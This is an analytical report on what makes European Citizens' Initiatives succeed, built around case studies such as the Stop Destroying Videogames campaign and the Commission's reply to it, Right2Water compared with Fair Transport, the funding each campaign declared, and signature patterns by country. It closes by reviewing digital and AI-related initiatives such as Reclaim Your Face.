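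Concreteness has the best record of the four. Every initiative in the three groups that collected more than 300,000 signatures was about something easy to picture, such as a caged hen, a video game that no longer works or a misleading label. The flight and bus initiatives show that concreteness is not enough by itself. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the subject, since none of the ten danger initiatives made its danger as concrete as the glyphosate campaign made pesticides. No well-organised initiative in the record gave a global catastrophe a recognisable victim and asked for one simple ban.

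### Organisers choose their own frames

Organisers choose their own causes and frames, and these choices are related to how strong their campaigns are. An experienced organisation with a large membership can judge what its supporters will sign and pick a demand it expects to win, while a few enthusiasts for a carbon allowance pick the policy they believe in, whether or not it is popular. The experienced organisation's frame will then seem to have won the signatures, even if its large membership accounts for most of them. A fair test would randomly assign frames to the same organisers and volunteers.

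The Forum's February 2026 infographic lists only three of the ten initiatives in the danger group as having reported at least €5,000 in funding. Two of those three, on fossil fuel advertising and pandemic medicines, collected the most signatures in the group. The other seven may have lacked an audience more than they lacked a good message.

One way to leave out initiatives that hardly campaigned is to count only those with at least 50,000 signatures, which large numbers of people must have seen. The median is then about 896,000 signatures for the four consumer initiatives and 105,000 for the six about dangers. This gap is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because the cutoff creates some of it by removing the consumer initiatives that did worst. Some of those may have reached plenty of people who did not care. Two of the four remaining consumer initiatives also campaigned for the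 same food labels.

A survey can deal with unequal campaigning better, because researchers put the same request to everyone. *Mobilizing Europe's citizens to take action on migration and climate change* (Giebler, Giesecke and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of voters in all 27 member states, conducted after the 2024 European elections, to measure willingness to support petitions on the two issues, including petitions from opposing political sides. The right-wing petition on migration attracted the most support.

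Climate campaigners can therefore lose to a rival cause even when neither side has more money or volunteers. But migration is not a consumer grievance, and the test compared political issues, not different ways of presenting the same one. Support for the petitions also varied considerably between countries. Giebler and colleagues found that national levels of grievance, habits of political participation, how politicised each issue was and the ideology of the government explained little of this variation.

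## Why did the videogames initiative succeed, and what did it win?

"Stop Destroying Videogames" is the best evidence for the claim about consumer grievances, since it is the only consumer initiative to have become valid. On 1 April 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft shut down its racing game *The Crew*, and people who had bought it could no longer play it. Heise's *"Stop Destroying Videogames" initiative reaches required number of signatures* describes the shutdown as the event that started the initiative. Ross Scott, an American YouTuber, started the Stop Killing Games movement in response. European supporters asked the Commission to register an initiative on 4 May, about a month after the shutdown.

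The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026) includes the organisers' full text. They wanted the EU to require publishers that sell or license games to European consumers to leave those games "in a functional (playable) state". A publisher could still close its servers, but it would first have to give players a reasonable way to keep playing without its involvement. The organisers did not want ownership of the games or any rights to make money from them, and they did not expect publishers to keep spending money on a game after leaving it playable.

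The organisers wrote mainly as cheated customers, accusing publishers of "effectively robbing customers of their purchases". They also argued that games are unique creative works and that destroying them "erases history". They named no company, although Ubisoft was the obvious example.

The initiative was slightly less of a pure consumer grievance than this suggests. At the meetings and hearings of 2026, the organisers stressed that they were targeting only games that companies had yet to develop, so nobody who had lost *The Crew* would have got it back. The official text doesn't mention this limit, so many people may have signed in the hope of saving games they already owned. Others probably signed on principle, as people did for the initiative on caged hens.

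### From 450,000 signatures to 1.4 million

The organisers collected signatures for the full twelve months, starting on 31 July 2024. They gathered nearly a quarter of their signatures in the first month, and then the count almost stopped growing.

| Date | Reported signatures | Added since previous count |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| End of September 2024 | 360,000 | 10,000 |
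| May 2025 | 440,000 | 80,000 |
| June 2025 | 450,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 July 2025 | 800,000 | 350,000 |
| 3 July 2025 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 July 2025 | 1,250,000 | 250,000 |
| 21 July 2025 | 1,400,000 | 150,000 |
| 31 July 2025 | 1,448,270 | 48,270 |

Every figure except the last is rounded. The early counts come from the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *How the 'Stop Destroying Videogames' ECI went viral* (2025), which also gives the organisers' side of the story, and from the Forum's earlier interview with them. Insider Gaming reported the counts for 2 and 3 July, Steininger's *Stop Killing Games* (2025) reported the count for 8 July, and GosuGamers reported the count for 21 July.

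From October 2024 to the start of June 2025, the initiative gained fewer than 400 signatures a day on average. At that rate it would have closed with less than half the signatures it needed. Pavel Zálešák, one of the organisers, told the Forum that "most people on our Discord server were pretty demotivated and pessimistic about it." (Discord is a chat platform popular with gamers.) He attended a gathering of initiative organisers in Brussels and came back determined to make one last push.

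The push began with a video in which Scott told his viewers that the initiative was virtually dead. He put much of the blame on Pirate Software, a popular streamer who had spoken out against it about ten months earlier, arguing that keeping old games alive would create extra work for developers. Scott thought the streamer had misled people about what the campaign wanted. Zálešák says the organisers had been reluctant to revive an old quarrel for attention, but thought people should know what had happened.

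The quarrel gave other content creators a story to cover. Several with very large audiences sided with the campaign, including MoistCr1TiKaL, Asmongold and PewDiePie, as did Notch, the creator of *Minecraft*. The initiative gained 160,000 signatures in one day, more than it had gained from September to June.

Around 4,000 volunteers helped spread the message. The organisers coordinated them on Discord, using a public server for the wider community and a private one for an inner circle of 70 to 80 people. Teams of about 20 joined the chat of a live broadcast together to get the streamer's attention. Some volunteers made small donations so that the streamer would read their message aloud. The organisers could also direct volunteers towards the countries where they most needed signatures.

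The gaming press helped too, though its coverage seems to have followed the surge more than caused it. Much of the July coverage reported new signature milestones. By then, according to PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games' EU initiative hits 1.4 million signatures*, the campaign had become prominent enough to make Ubisoft's chief executive uncomfortable at a shareholders' meeting.

The fast growth also raised fears that someone was submitting fake signatures. PC Gamer reported this concern in July 2025, and the organisers urged people to keep signing to build a buffer. National authorities later removed only a normal share of the signatures. They would probably have removed more if there had been large-scale fraud, unless they failed to detect it.

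### Did the grievance or the attention bring the signatures?

The surge in signatures came when far more people suddenly heard about the initiative from entertainers they already followed. On the best day of the surge, it collected more than 400 times as many signatures as on an average day during the slump. The wording can't explain that difference, because people signed the same official text in May as in July 2025. The problem it described hadn't changed either, since publishers had been shutting down games all along.

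Campaigners did, however, change what they told people outside the official text. In the first months, they said that companies were taking away games people had paid for. In the summer, supporters also heard that a good cause was about to fail because a well-known critic had misrepresented it, and that they had only weeks to save it. This new message was as much about the campaign as about videogames, and it may have caused some of the surge. The large channels, the quarrel and the approaching deadline all came at the same time, so the signature counts can't show how much each contributed.

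It is also unclear whether Pirate Software caused the slump. The timing of his criticism roughly fits, but a campaign that first reaches its keenest supporters will often slow down once they have signed, even if nobody attacks it.

The grievance still mattered in two ways. First, a threat to the games that creators play with their audiences was an obvious subject for gaming channels. A campaign about airline refunds or carbon prices would have had much more trouble getting them to cover it. Second, people who hear about a campaign sign only if they care about it. Viewers could understand the problem and the remedy in a minute or two, and many had probably lost access to a game themselves.

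The case suggests that a concrete loss can attract a million signatures once a very large audience hears about it from people they trust, which is a more modest claim than the one about consumer grievances in general. The same loss attracted little support during the eight months when few new people heard about it.

That audience existed before the campaign. Three in four Europeans play videogames, according to the Commission, and many watch other people play them online. Scott already had viewers, which may account for many of the 350,000 signatures in the first month. The audience was also spread across Europe, since publishers sell the same games in every country and usually shut them down everywhere at once. This probably helped the initiative pass the national threshold in a record 24 countries. In Germany, where the threshold was just under 68,000, about 230,000 people had signed by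 early July, Heise reported. "Eat ORIGINal", by contrast, relied heavily on one Italian farmers' union.

### What the publishers objected to

The main trade association for publishers, Video Games Europe, responded as the initiative passed a million signatures. The law firm Bristows quotes the association's statement that ending online services "must be an option" when a game is no longer commercially viable. The association argued that the proposals would make online games "prohibitively expensive to create" and limit developers' choices. It also objected to letting players run private servers. Publishers protect players' data, remove illegal content and police abusive behaviour on official servers. The association warned that private servers would lack these protections and that the game's owners could still be liable.

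The association and the European Games Developer Federation gave the Commission more technical reasons in 2026. Companies might have to rebuild a game extensively so that it no longer depends on their servers or on the systems that catch cheats and sell items to players. Many games also contain material that the publisher has licensed for a limited time, such as the real car brands in a racing game, and the publisher may have no right to keep supplying it after the licence expires.

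The organisers limited their demand to future games, which partly answers this. Rebuilding an old game is expensive, but a developer that knows the rule from the start can plan for the game's closure and negotiate licences that let existing owners keep playing. Suggested methods include adding an offline mode or giving players the server software when official support ends. USC's *European Stop Killing Games Initiative Challenges Game* reports that Ubisoft plans offline modes for *The Crew 2* and *The Crew Motorfest*, the successors of the game that started the dispute. This shows that at least some connected games can survive without their servers, though not what it would cost to do the same for every game.

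The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and its French member Que Choisir Ensemble told the Commission that certain single-player games would be especially easy to keep playable, because they connect to the internet only to check that the player is a genuine customer. A publisher could remove that check and do no further work on the game. The Commission acknowledged that games from smaller studios tend to remain playable, and that fans often revive closed games by working out how the servers behaved.

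In their May 2025 interview with the Forum, the organisers said they also hoped to preserve online games such as *Sea of Thieves*, *Valorant* and *World of Warcraft*. The publishers' concerns about safety and moderation are more persuasive for these games, because thousands of strangers meet in them. The organisers' demand for a "reasonably functional" state would allow a reduced version of such games, but somebody would have to decide how much reduction is reasonable. A demand covering only single-player games would have been easier to defend, though it might have excited fewer people.

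### What the Commission replied

After national authorities verified 1,294,188 signatures, the organisers submitted the initiative on 26 January 2026. They met the Commission on 23 February and had their hearing in Parliament on 16 April. The European Economic and Social Committee held another hearing on 19 May, and the full Parliament debated the initiative on 21 May. The Commission replied on 16 June.

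It declined to propose a law. An obligation to keep games playable "would not be proportionate", it concluded, for several reasons:

- **Intellectual property.** Under copyright law, the owners of a game may set the conditions on which others use it, including when a licence ends. Keeping a game running could also affect trademarks in it and reveal trade secrets in the server software.
- **Cost.** Companies would have to pay for engineering, testing and renewed licences. The Commission noted that 26% of European game developers had lost their jobs within twelve months in 2024 and 2025.
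- **Safety and reputation.** Players might face greater security risks once a publisher stopped supporting a game, and the publisher's reputation might suffer for something it no longer controlled.
- **Freedom to do business.** Companies in the digital world, like those offline, may in principle stop offering a service.
- **Existing law.** Consumers already have rights to information and, in some cases, to a refund.

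The Commission's refusal was a political judgement, like several earlier ones, and did not claim that the EU lacks the power to act. The Commission wrote that lawmakers would have to balance owners' rights against those of consumers, and that an obligation to keep games playable would risk harming owners' rights. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) takes the reply to mean that copyright prohibits such a law, which is a stronger claim than the Commission made.

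Some of its reasoning is thin. It did not estimate what the obligation would cost. It also rejected a single rule for all games without considering a limited rule for those that need a connection only to identify the player, even though it had described such games earlier in the same document and recorded the consumer groups' point about them.

The argument about existing rights is more substantial. EU law requires sellers to tell consumers before they buy how long a contract will last or on what conditions it can end. If a company stops supplying a game sooner than a buyer could reasonably expect, the buyer may be entitled to a partial refund. In the Commission's example, somebody who pays for five years in advance and loses the game after four can reclaim the price of the fifth year. Refunds can also cover items bought in the game and unspent virtual money.

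This helps less when a publisher sells a game for a single price and names no end date, the practice the campaign was started to challenge. The player must then establish, case by case, how long a game of that kind should last. The relevant directive has applied since January 2022, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how it should work. The Commission hopes the prospect of refunds will encourage companies to support games for longer, but they could instead clearly state a short lifespan in advance, which would lower what buyers may reasonably expect.

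A refund is also not the remedy the organisers wanted. BEUC and Que Choisir Ensemble told the Commission that players mainly want to keep the games they bought, not to be compensated. Refunds don't address the cultural loss either, for which the Commission offered only possible partnerships between publishers and heritage institutions.

Instead of a law, the Commission promised to begin talks with the industry and consumer representatives by the end of 2026 "to explore the possibility" of a code of conduct that companies would write and follow voluntarily. The code could cover how publishers retire games and could lead online shops to label games that may stop working. The Commission's formal reply commits it only to discussing a code, although The Brussels Times' *EU faces tension over videogame 'end-of-life' rules as players demand change* described the talks as meant to draw one up. The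 Commission also promised to report on the directive by the end of the year, with attention to discontinued games, and to make consumers more aware of their rights.

A voluntary code might still have some force. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks it could become a de facto benchmark. For example, if most publishers promised six months' notice before a shutdown, a company that gave a week's notice would find it harder to argue that it had met its customers' reasonable expectations. But the publishers who opposed the law would help write the code, and they would not have to promise much.

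A concrete grievance therefore won signatures but not legislation. To sign, people only had to recognise the loss and think it unfair. The Commission had to judge whether the remedy was proportionate, and it gave more weight to the companies that would have to pay for it. A vivid description of the loss made little difference to that judgment. An initiative on AI risk would face the same test, however its organisers had framed the issue to win signatures.

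### The campaign turns to Parliament

The organisers had expected the refusal. Scott said the same day that the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*). They now planned to have Parliament add rules on the end of a game's life to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law the Commission was already preparing. Members of Parliament could try to amend that Act even though the Commission had refused a separate law. Moritz Katzner, another organiser, announced plans to adapt a Californian bill for the EU and to build a team for "Stop Killing The Internet", the new initiative on online identity checks.

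Scott claims that a majority in Parliament supports the campaign. Techdirt quotes him as saying that 45 members had signed a call for the Commission to legislate. That is about 6% of all members. Many others may be sympathetic, but members have not yet voted on an amendment, and expressing sympathy at a hearing does not commit them to supporting one.

Meanwhile, another proposal has put the campaign on the defensive. The EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would set safety requirements for social networks, online games and AI chatbots used by minors. Parker (2026), in *Advocacy Group Stop Killing Games Sounds Alarm On EU Kids Act*, reports Scott's warning that the law would require players to identify themselves and "make all private game servers illegal". If he is right, players would lose one of the main ways to keep playing a game after its publisher abandons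 it. Parker confirms that the passages Scott quoted from a leaked draft match the official text, but Scott may still have misread their legal effect. The proposal's definition of a videogame is also unclear.

The Commission presented the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would ban the sale of loot boxes, which are bundles of random items, to players under 18. Games would also have to show the real-money price of items bought with virtual currency. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that preserving games is not among the main measures and that the campaign still plans to ask members of Parliament to add it. *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026), which goes through the leaked draft article by article, mentions no rule on shutdowns either.

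The proposal shows that the Commission is willing to impose costly rules on games companies when those rules serve its own priorities. Its consumer strategy had made fairness online a priority in November 2025, two months before the organisers submitted their signatures. Protecting children from manipulative sales methods fitted that strategy, and the Commission went ahead even though the industry was bound to complain about the cost of this too.

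The two trade bodies that had opposed the initiative called the Act "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" within hours, as The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported. They will lobby hard against the measures already in it, so an additional rule on shutdowns will meet strong resistance. Lawmakers could also give up that rule to keep the protections for children.

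Outside the EU, the campaign's results are also mixed. Nearly 140,000 people had signed a parallel British petition by July 2025, but the UK government replied that it had "no plans to amend UK consumer law on disabling video games". In California, the Protect Our Games Act had cleared a committee by late May 2026, and legislators were still considering it when the Commission replied to the initiative. In Brussels, Parliament and the Council have only just begun work on the Digital Fairness Act. Even if the campaign has the majority it claims in Parliament, the Council would also have to accept the amendment, and the new rules would apply only after a transition period of about a year.

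## How much was due to organisation and money rather than framing?

Organisation and publicity probably explain more of these results than framing does, although no study has fully separated their effects. The successful initiatives with the best-documented campaigns could all reach millions of people, through large membership organisations, television or online celebrities. Money mattered less. Five initiatives became valid after declaring under €25,000 in funding each, while one that declared more than €730,000 collected less than a quarter of the signatures it needed.

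### Right2Water and Fair Transport

The closest comparison of a success with a failure is between two initiatives led by European trade union federations. In *Why Do some Labour Alliances Succeed in Politicizing Europe across Borders?*, Szabó, Golden and Erne (2022) asked why Right2Water passed a million signatures while Fair Transport, which demanded equal treatment for all transport workers, collected about 200,000. They used internal documents, observed union events and interviewed union officials, employers and activists in 22 interviews.

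Comparing a matched pair of campaigns rules out some explanations for why only one succeeded, namely anything the two had in common and any advantage the losing campaign had. Szabó and colleagues organised their evidence with qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records which possible causes were present in each case and looks for combinations associated with success.

The two federations had a lot in common. Both are umbrella bodies for national unions, with fewer than 20 staff each, and neither could order its members to collect signatures. Each had lobbied and demonstrated against EU plans to open its sector to competition, but had never run an initiative.

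The transport federation even looked like the stronger one. It had organised cross-border strikes, which are harder to arrange than a signature drive. It had more than twice the budget, which paid for a public affairs agency and a full-time official. It also invited one of the Right2Water organisers to a seminar to explain how they did it.

| | Right2Water | Fair Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | November 2012 to November 2013 | September 2015 to September 2016 |
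| Signatures reported | Over 1.8 million | About 200,000 |
| Countries over threshold | 13 | 3 |
| Budget | €140,000 | €322,000 |
| Main appeal | Water is a human right and must not be privatised | Competition in transport should be fair |
| Allies | Slightly more social movements than unions | Few outside the unions |
| Opponent | The Commission and two large water companies | No clear one |
| EU policy at the time | A draft law threatened public water services | Most of the sector was already open to competition |

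Szabó and colleagues call the alliance between unions and social movements the most decisive of the factors the organisers could control. Environmental groups, water campaigners and other movements made up 53% of the organisations that helped collect signatures for Right2Water. Publicly owned water companies joined too, so some employers were on the same side as the unions. The campaign also had well-known supporters in several countries. After the co-host of a satirical German television show asked viewers to sign, the number of signatures rose sharply in Germany and Austria.

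The threat of privatisation made this alliance possible. The Commission's draft Concessions Directive would have set common rules for contracting out water services, and German municipal suppliers feared it would threaten how they worked. Consumer groups, unions and local water companies could all oppose the same law and name the two companies most likely to benefit, Veolia and Suez.

The EU had done most of its transport liberalisation years before, and the remaining pressure came from competition between workers. Scandinavian unions worried about road hauliers from eastern Europe undercutting wages, while railway unions wanted to delay further rail liberalisation. The federation tried to satisfy both groups, and its text lost focus. Governments, employers and media in central and eastern Europe portrayed the initiative as an attack on their workers' freedom to work abroad. The initiative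 met the threshold only in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden.

Szabó and colleagues also list framing among the causes, so the comparison favours organisation over framing less clearly than the emphasis on alliances might suggest. The term "fairness" was vague, and it implied that competition was acceptable, which put off the radical French union CGT. An official in the transport federation later conceded that presenting the issue purely as one of industrial relations might have been a mistake. The two campaigns differed in their allies, message, opponent and political circumstances, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

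Comparing the two campaigns is more useful for ruling out explanations. Neither a larger budget nor a record of organising mass action was enough. The result also counts against the idea that people mobilise best for their own interests. Other researchers had argued that international union campaigns do better when they stick to their members' pay and conditions. Fair Transport was closer to that model, but it did far worse than a campaign about a public good.

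### Networks and sudden publicity

Preukschat also used qualitative comparative analysis in *Is the European Citizen's Initiative advancing EU legitimacy?*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research. She surveyed organisers about their resources, publicity and framing to find out what produces many signatures. She concluded that organisational capacity and media activities were crucial, and did not name framing as crucial. This is only modest support for the view that organisation matters more than framing, because her abstract doesn't give the number of initiatives and organisers are not impartial judges of their own campaigns.

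Weisskircher's *The European Citizens' Initiative – A More Democratic Union?* is a case study of "Stop Vivisection" that uses Right2Water for comparison. It draws on interviews with people involved and official data on where the supporters lived. It describes animal experiments as a low-salience issue, meaning that most of the public was not thinking about it. If so, the organisers must have done a great deal to create the support behind the million signatures, rather than just collecting signatures from people who already cared.

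The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Stop Vivisection* (2021) reports that the initiative's organisers had an alliance of more than 250 organisations and built a strong network in one country at a time, using each to help start the next. A private sponsor also paid for a television campaign in Italy, which the organisers considered crucial to reaching a million signatures.

Thierse and Weisskircher argue in *Demobilization or Venue-Shop Till You Drop?* that initiatives have needed the active involvement of intermediary organisations, the groups that connect citizens with politics, to reach a million signatures. Two recent successes don't fit this claim well. One is the videogames initiative, which online entertainers rescued in its last month.

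The other is the initiative on conversion practices, which Mattéo Garguilo, one of its organisers, described in the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Shades of success* (2025). He and his fellow students in Lyon had no office, staff or budget, and after eleven months they had collected only 250,000 signatures. Six days before the deadline, the Belgian singer Angèle shared their link. Tens of thousands of people then signed every hour, and the initiative closed with about 1.25 million signatures.

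At least four of the fifteen valid initiatives therefore received a large boost from television or celebrities. This fits Preukschat's finding about the media, but the evidence comes mostly from people explaining their own success. Nobody has counted the failed initiatives that also had a celebrity's support. An endorsement works only if the audience is willing to act on it, and a singer is more likely to endorse a cause that her fans already care about.

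### What money bought

The Forum's February 2026 infographic lists the funding organisers declared. The table includes the first fourteen valid initiatives and five well-funded failures. Signature counts are verified for the valid initiatives and reported for the others.

| Initiative | Declared funding | Signatures | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | €2.16 million | 1,217,916 | Yes |
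| Fur Free Europe | €1.90 million | 1,502,319 | Yes |
| My Voice, My Choice | €923,000 | 1,124,513 | Yes |
| Good Clothes, Fair Pay | €730,516 | 240,180 | No |
| End the Slaughter Age | €565,202 | 844,650 | No |
| End the Cage Age | €392,000 | 1,397,113 | Yes |
| Minority SafePack | €348,500 | about 1,125,000 | Yes |
| Ban Glyphosate | €328,400 | 1,070,865 | Yes |
| Fair Transport | €322,000 | about 200,000 | No |
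| Save Bees and Farmers | €282,900 | 1,054,973 | Yes |
| Tax the Rich | €166,576 | 357,155 | No |
| Ban Fossil Fuel Advertising | €166,357 | 279,280 | No |
| One of Us | €159,200 | about 1,700,000 | Yes |
| Right2Water | €140,000 | about 1,660,000 | Yes |
| Stop Vivisection | €20,000 to €24,000 | 1,173,130 | Yes |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | €20,000 to €24,000 | 1,294,188 | Yes |
| Stop Finning | €17,400 | about 1,120,000 | Yes |
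| Cohesion policy | €11,900 | 1,269,351 | Yes |
| Ban on conversion practices | None | 1,128,063 | Yes |

The fourteen winners declared a median of about €220,000 in funding, and two animal welfare initiatives account for 60% of the total. The cosmetics campaign's 22 sponsors included PETA and the cosmetics brand Dove, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum. That campaign declared about €1.77 per verified signature, while "One of Us", the most-signed valid initiative, declared less than ten cents per signature.

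Well-funded initiatives still succeed more often. By February 2026, twenty had declared more than €100,000 in funding, and nine of those became valid. Of the roughly 80 others that ran to the end, only six became valid, including the EU–Israel initiative, which had declared about €32,000 one month after it began collecting signatures.

This doesn't prove that money produces signatures. Sponsors prefer campaigns they expect to win, and an organisation able to raise €300,000 usually also has members and experience. The reporting rules also widen the gap in declared funding a little. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *How to report financial support* explains that organisers who reach a million signatures must keep declaring funds until they submit the initiative, whereas those who fall short stop when collection closes.

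The declared totals also leave out much of what a campaign uses. Organisers must report in-kind support from organisations, with its estimated value where they can, but they don't have to report individual volunteers or amounts of up to €500 from any one sponsor. The totals therefore exclude the work of the videogames campaign's 4,000 volunteers, as well as the publicity that campaign got from YouTubers and the students in Lyon got from Angèle. A campaign that declared almost no money may have had help that would have been expensive to buy.

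"Good Clothes, Fair Pay" failed despite having plenty of money and allies. It sought an EU law to make clothing companies pay the workers in their supply chains a living wage. It had collected 240,180 signatures by July 2023, according to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *More than 240,000 European citizens demand a Living Wage* (2023). Its funding works out at about €3 per signature. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Good Clothes, Fair Pay campaign launched!* describes a broad coalition behind what it called the biggest European campaign ever on living wages.

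Its framing also had much in common with that of the successful initiatives. The victims were garment workers earning about half of what they needed to live on, and the harm was already happening. So a coalition and an easily pictured victim don't guarantee success, even together. The demand may have been a weakness because it was harder to explain than a fur ban. It asked companies to put in place, monitor and disclose plans for paying people in other countries. Shoppers may also have suspected that clothes would cost more.

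### Why some countries sign more than others

Germans provided 28% of the verified signatures for the first fourteen valid initiatives (4,976,032 of 17,791,485), though Germany has less than a fifth of the EU's population. Hungary is far ahead per capita, with signatures equal to 16.3% of its population, compared with 5.9% in Germany and 2.0% in Poland. Someone who signed several initiatives is counted once for each.

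Differences in signing rates between countries reflect particular campaigns more than national habits. Hungary has the highest rate in the EU, yet its authorities certified only 62 signatures for "Eat ORIGINal". Much of Hungary's total probably came from the initiatives on national minorities and regional cultures, because they mattered to Hungarian-speaking minorities in neighbouring countries and to their supporters in Hungary.

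Germany's lead also depends on which initiatives are counted. The Forum's May 2024 infographic shows that Germans gave 4,473,404 signatures to the first ten valid initiatives, or 34% of the total. They gave only about 10% of the signatures for the next four, which included the one run by students in France. None of those four relied on the German environmental and animal-protection groups that had helped earlier campaigns.

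Croatia changed in the opposite direction. In *Too Far to Reach?*, Vidačak, Munta and Matan (2025) tried to explain why Croatians had provided only 0.58% of the signatures for the first ten valid initiatives, although they make up about 0.85% of the EU's population. They held focus groups with students and interviewed Croatian organisations. The main obstacles they found were that few people knew about initiatives, many doubted that signing would achieve anything, and the procedure seemed complicated. Croatian groups also tended to join campaigns as passive partners because they lacked the resources to lead.

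By February 2026, however, Croatia's share of all signatures had risen to 0.99%, which means it provided about 2% of those for the latest four initiatives. Its earlier share was low partly because Croatia joined the EU only in July 2013, when the first two successful campaigns were well under way. But trust in institutions and knowledge of EU procedures can hardly have improved enough to explain the rest of the rise. A likelier cause is "My Voice, My Choice", whose organisers ran it from neighbouring Slovenia and had partners in the region.

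"Fur Free Europe" shows how a strong local organisation can affect the number of signatures. The initiative got 101,645 signatures in Sweden, nearly as many as in France, which has more than six times as many people. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Fur Free Europe* (2024) lists the Swedish group Djurens Rätt as the third-largest sponsor, with €148,835. Swedes may also care more about fur farming than the French do, which could explain both the signatures and the group's strength.

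Most successful initiatives have found it easier to meet the signature thresholds in seven countries than to collect a million signatures overall. All fifteen met the threshold in at least eight countries, and thirteen met it in eleven or more. Large countries matter because they supply many of the signatures. Without its 518,534 German signatures, "Fur Free Europe" would have ended with about 984,000. The cosmetics initiative would also have fallen short without the 257,988 German signatures reported in the Deutscher Tierschutzbund's *European Citizens' Initiative for a Europe without animal testing*. The videogames initiative received about 233,000 signatures from Germany, according to heise online's *Citizens' initiative*, but would have passed a million without them.

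Less successful campaigns depend more on a few large countries. France, Italy and Germany provided 51% of the signatures for the fourteen valid initiatives, compared with 67% of those that organisers of other initiatives reported between January 2020 and February 2026. Almost half of all EU citizens live in those three countries, so the valid initiatives' split between them and the rest of the EU was close to that of the population. Reaching people elsewhere takes partners who speak the language and know the local media.

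Organisers disagree about how widely to spread their effort. The "Stop Vivisection" organisers advise meeting the thresholds by focusing on countries with strong partners (European Citizens' Initiative Forum, *Stop Vivisection*, 2020). The fur campaigners tried to cover as many countries as possible and warned against aiming for only seven. Their approach makes a failure in any one country less damaging, but few new campaigns could afford it.

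### Vivid victims and strong organisations

Animal welfare has the highest success rate of the subjects compared so far. Its victims are easy to picture, but it also has permanent organisations with members, staff and mailing lists, so its record can't show which of these matters more.

The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Fur Free Europe* describes how much the fur campaigners had in place before they began collecting signatures. Eurogroup for Animals, which led the campaign, has more than 90 member groups, and a third of them had long worked against fur. The organisers recruited 82 partners and gave them ready-made publicity materials. Each animal initiative also made the next one easier. The fur organisers had learned from the initiatives on cages and cosmetics, and they used the results of similar campaigns to set a target for each country.

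Organisers of the climate initiatives had far fewer resources. Timothée Galvert told the Forum that his student team spent about €1,500 on the initiative to tax aviation fuel. They had four months to prepare and knew "from day one" that they would never reach a million signatures, so they used the initiative to draw attention to the tax exemption. Its low total is therefore almost no evidence of how the public responds to warnings about the climate.

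Comparing animal welfare initiatives with each other helps a little, because they could all appeal to the same kind of supporter. The five successful ones declared between €17,400 and €2.16 million in funding, yet their verified signatures ranged only from 1.1 to 1.5 million. "End the Slaughter Age" declared more funding than "End the Cage Age" but collected about 550,000 fewer signatures. For a cause with so many existing supporters, the organisers' demands seem to have mattered more than the money they raised. But different groups ran these two campaigns, and one may have had stronger partners.

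The initiative on conversion practices, like the one on videogames, was heading for failure until sudden publicity raised its daily signatures more than a hundredfold, with no change to the official text. The record contains no example of a change in wording having so large an effect, but no campaign has tested such a change.

Even a comparison of equally strong organisations would not fully isolate the effect of framing. People join and give money to animal charities partly because they can easily imagine animals suffering, and over decades that appeal has helped build the organisations that now collect the signatures. Treating their strength as unrelated to the cause would therefore understate the importance of framing. Ignoring their strength would overstate it by crediting an initiative's wording with the work of organisations that existed long before the initiative.

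## How have initiatives on AI and digital technology fared?

No registered initiative appears to have been about catastrophic AI risk. None of the 128 titles listed on citizens-initiative.eu on 15 October 2026 concerns it, and the European Commission's news page shows no such registration up to 12 November. The list omits a few recent registrations, so an exception is possible but unlikely. The record therefore contains no direct test of whether an initiative warning of AI catastrophe could collect a million signatures.

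The closest evidence comes from initiatives on digital technology, a few of which involve AI. Apart from the videogames initiative, no digital initiative with a known signature count had reached 100,000 by mid-October 2026.

| Initiative | Main demand | Status | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Destroying Videogames | Keep games playable | Closed July 2025 | 1,448,270 |
| Stop (((5G))) | Protect people from mobile network radiation | Closed March 2023 | 83,159 |
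| Reclaim Your Face | Ban biometric mass surveillance | Closed August 2022 | 78,092 |
| Stop Killing The Internet | Keep online identity and age checks voluntary | Opened August 2026 | 56,823 |
| Freedom to share | Legalise private sharing of copyrighted files | Withdrawn June 2022 | 2,248 |
| European Digital Space (.IA) | Secure an internet domain for trusted AI | Opened October 2026 | 1,206 |
| European Public Social Network | Set up a publicly funded social network | Opened September 2026 | Possibly 22 |

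The 5G initiative is the only one in the table that warned mainly of physical harm from a new technology. Its low signature total is a poor guide to how people would respond to AI warnings, because health authorities generally consider 5G safe within existing exposure limits, while many leading AI researchers take the dangers of advanced AI seriously.

### Reclaim Your Face

Reclaim Your Face is the closest thing to a completed initiative on AI in the record. Its official title was "Civil society initiative for a ban on biometric mass surveillance practices". The organisers wanted an EU law to stop governments and companies from indiscriminately tracking people in public by their faces or other bodily features. AI systems make such tracking possible on a large scale. European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, coordinated the campaign, and dozens of other organisations joined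 it.

The campaign's name was much more concrete than its official title and presented surveillance as a personal loss. The wrong it opposed was already happening, since police forces and companies in several countries were using facial recognition. Yet the initiative collected less than 8% of the signatures it needed.

The pandemic only partly explains the result of Reclaim Your Face. The initiative collected signatures from February 2021 to August 2022, longer than the usual twelve months, because the EU extended deadlines during the pandemic. Five initiatives passed a million signatures between 2020 and 2023, and three of them also benefited from the pandemic measures, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023). "Right to Cure" closed on the same day as Reclaim Your Face with more than three times as many signatures, although it had started a few months earlier.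 The cosmetics initiative closed a month later and had more than 1.2 million signatures verified.

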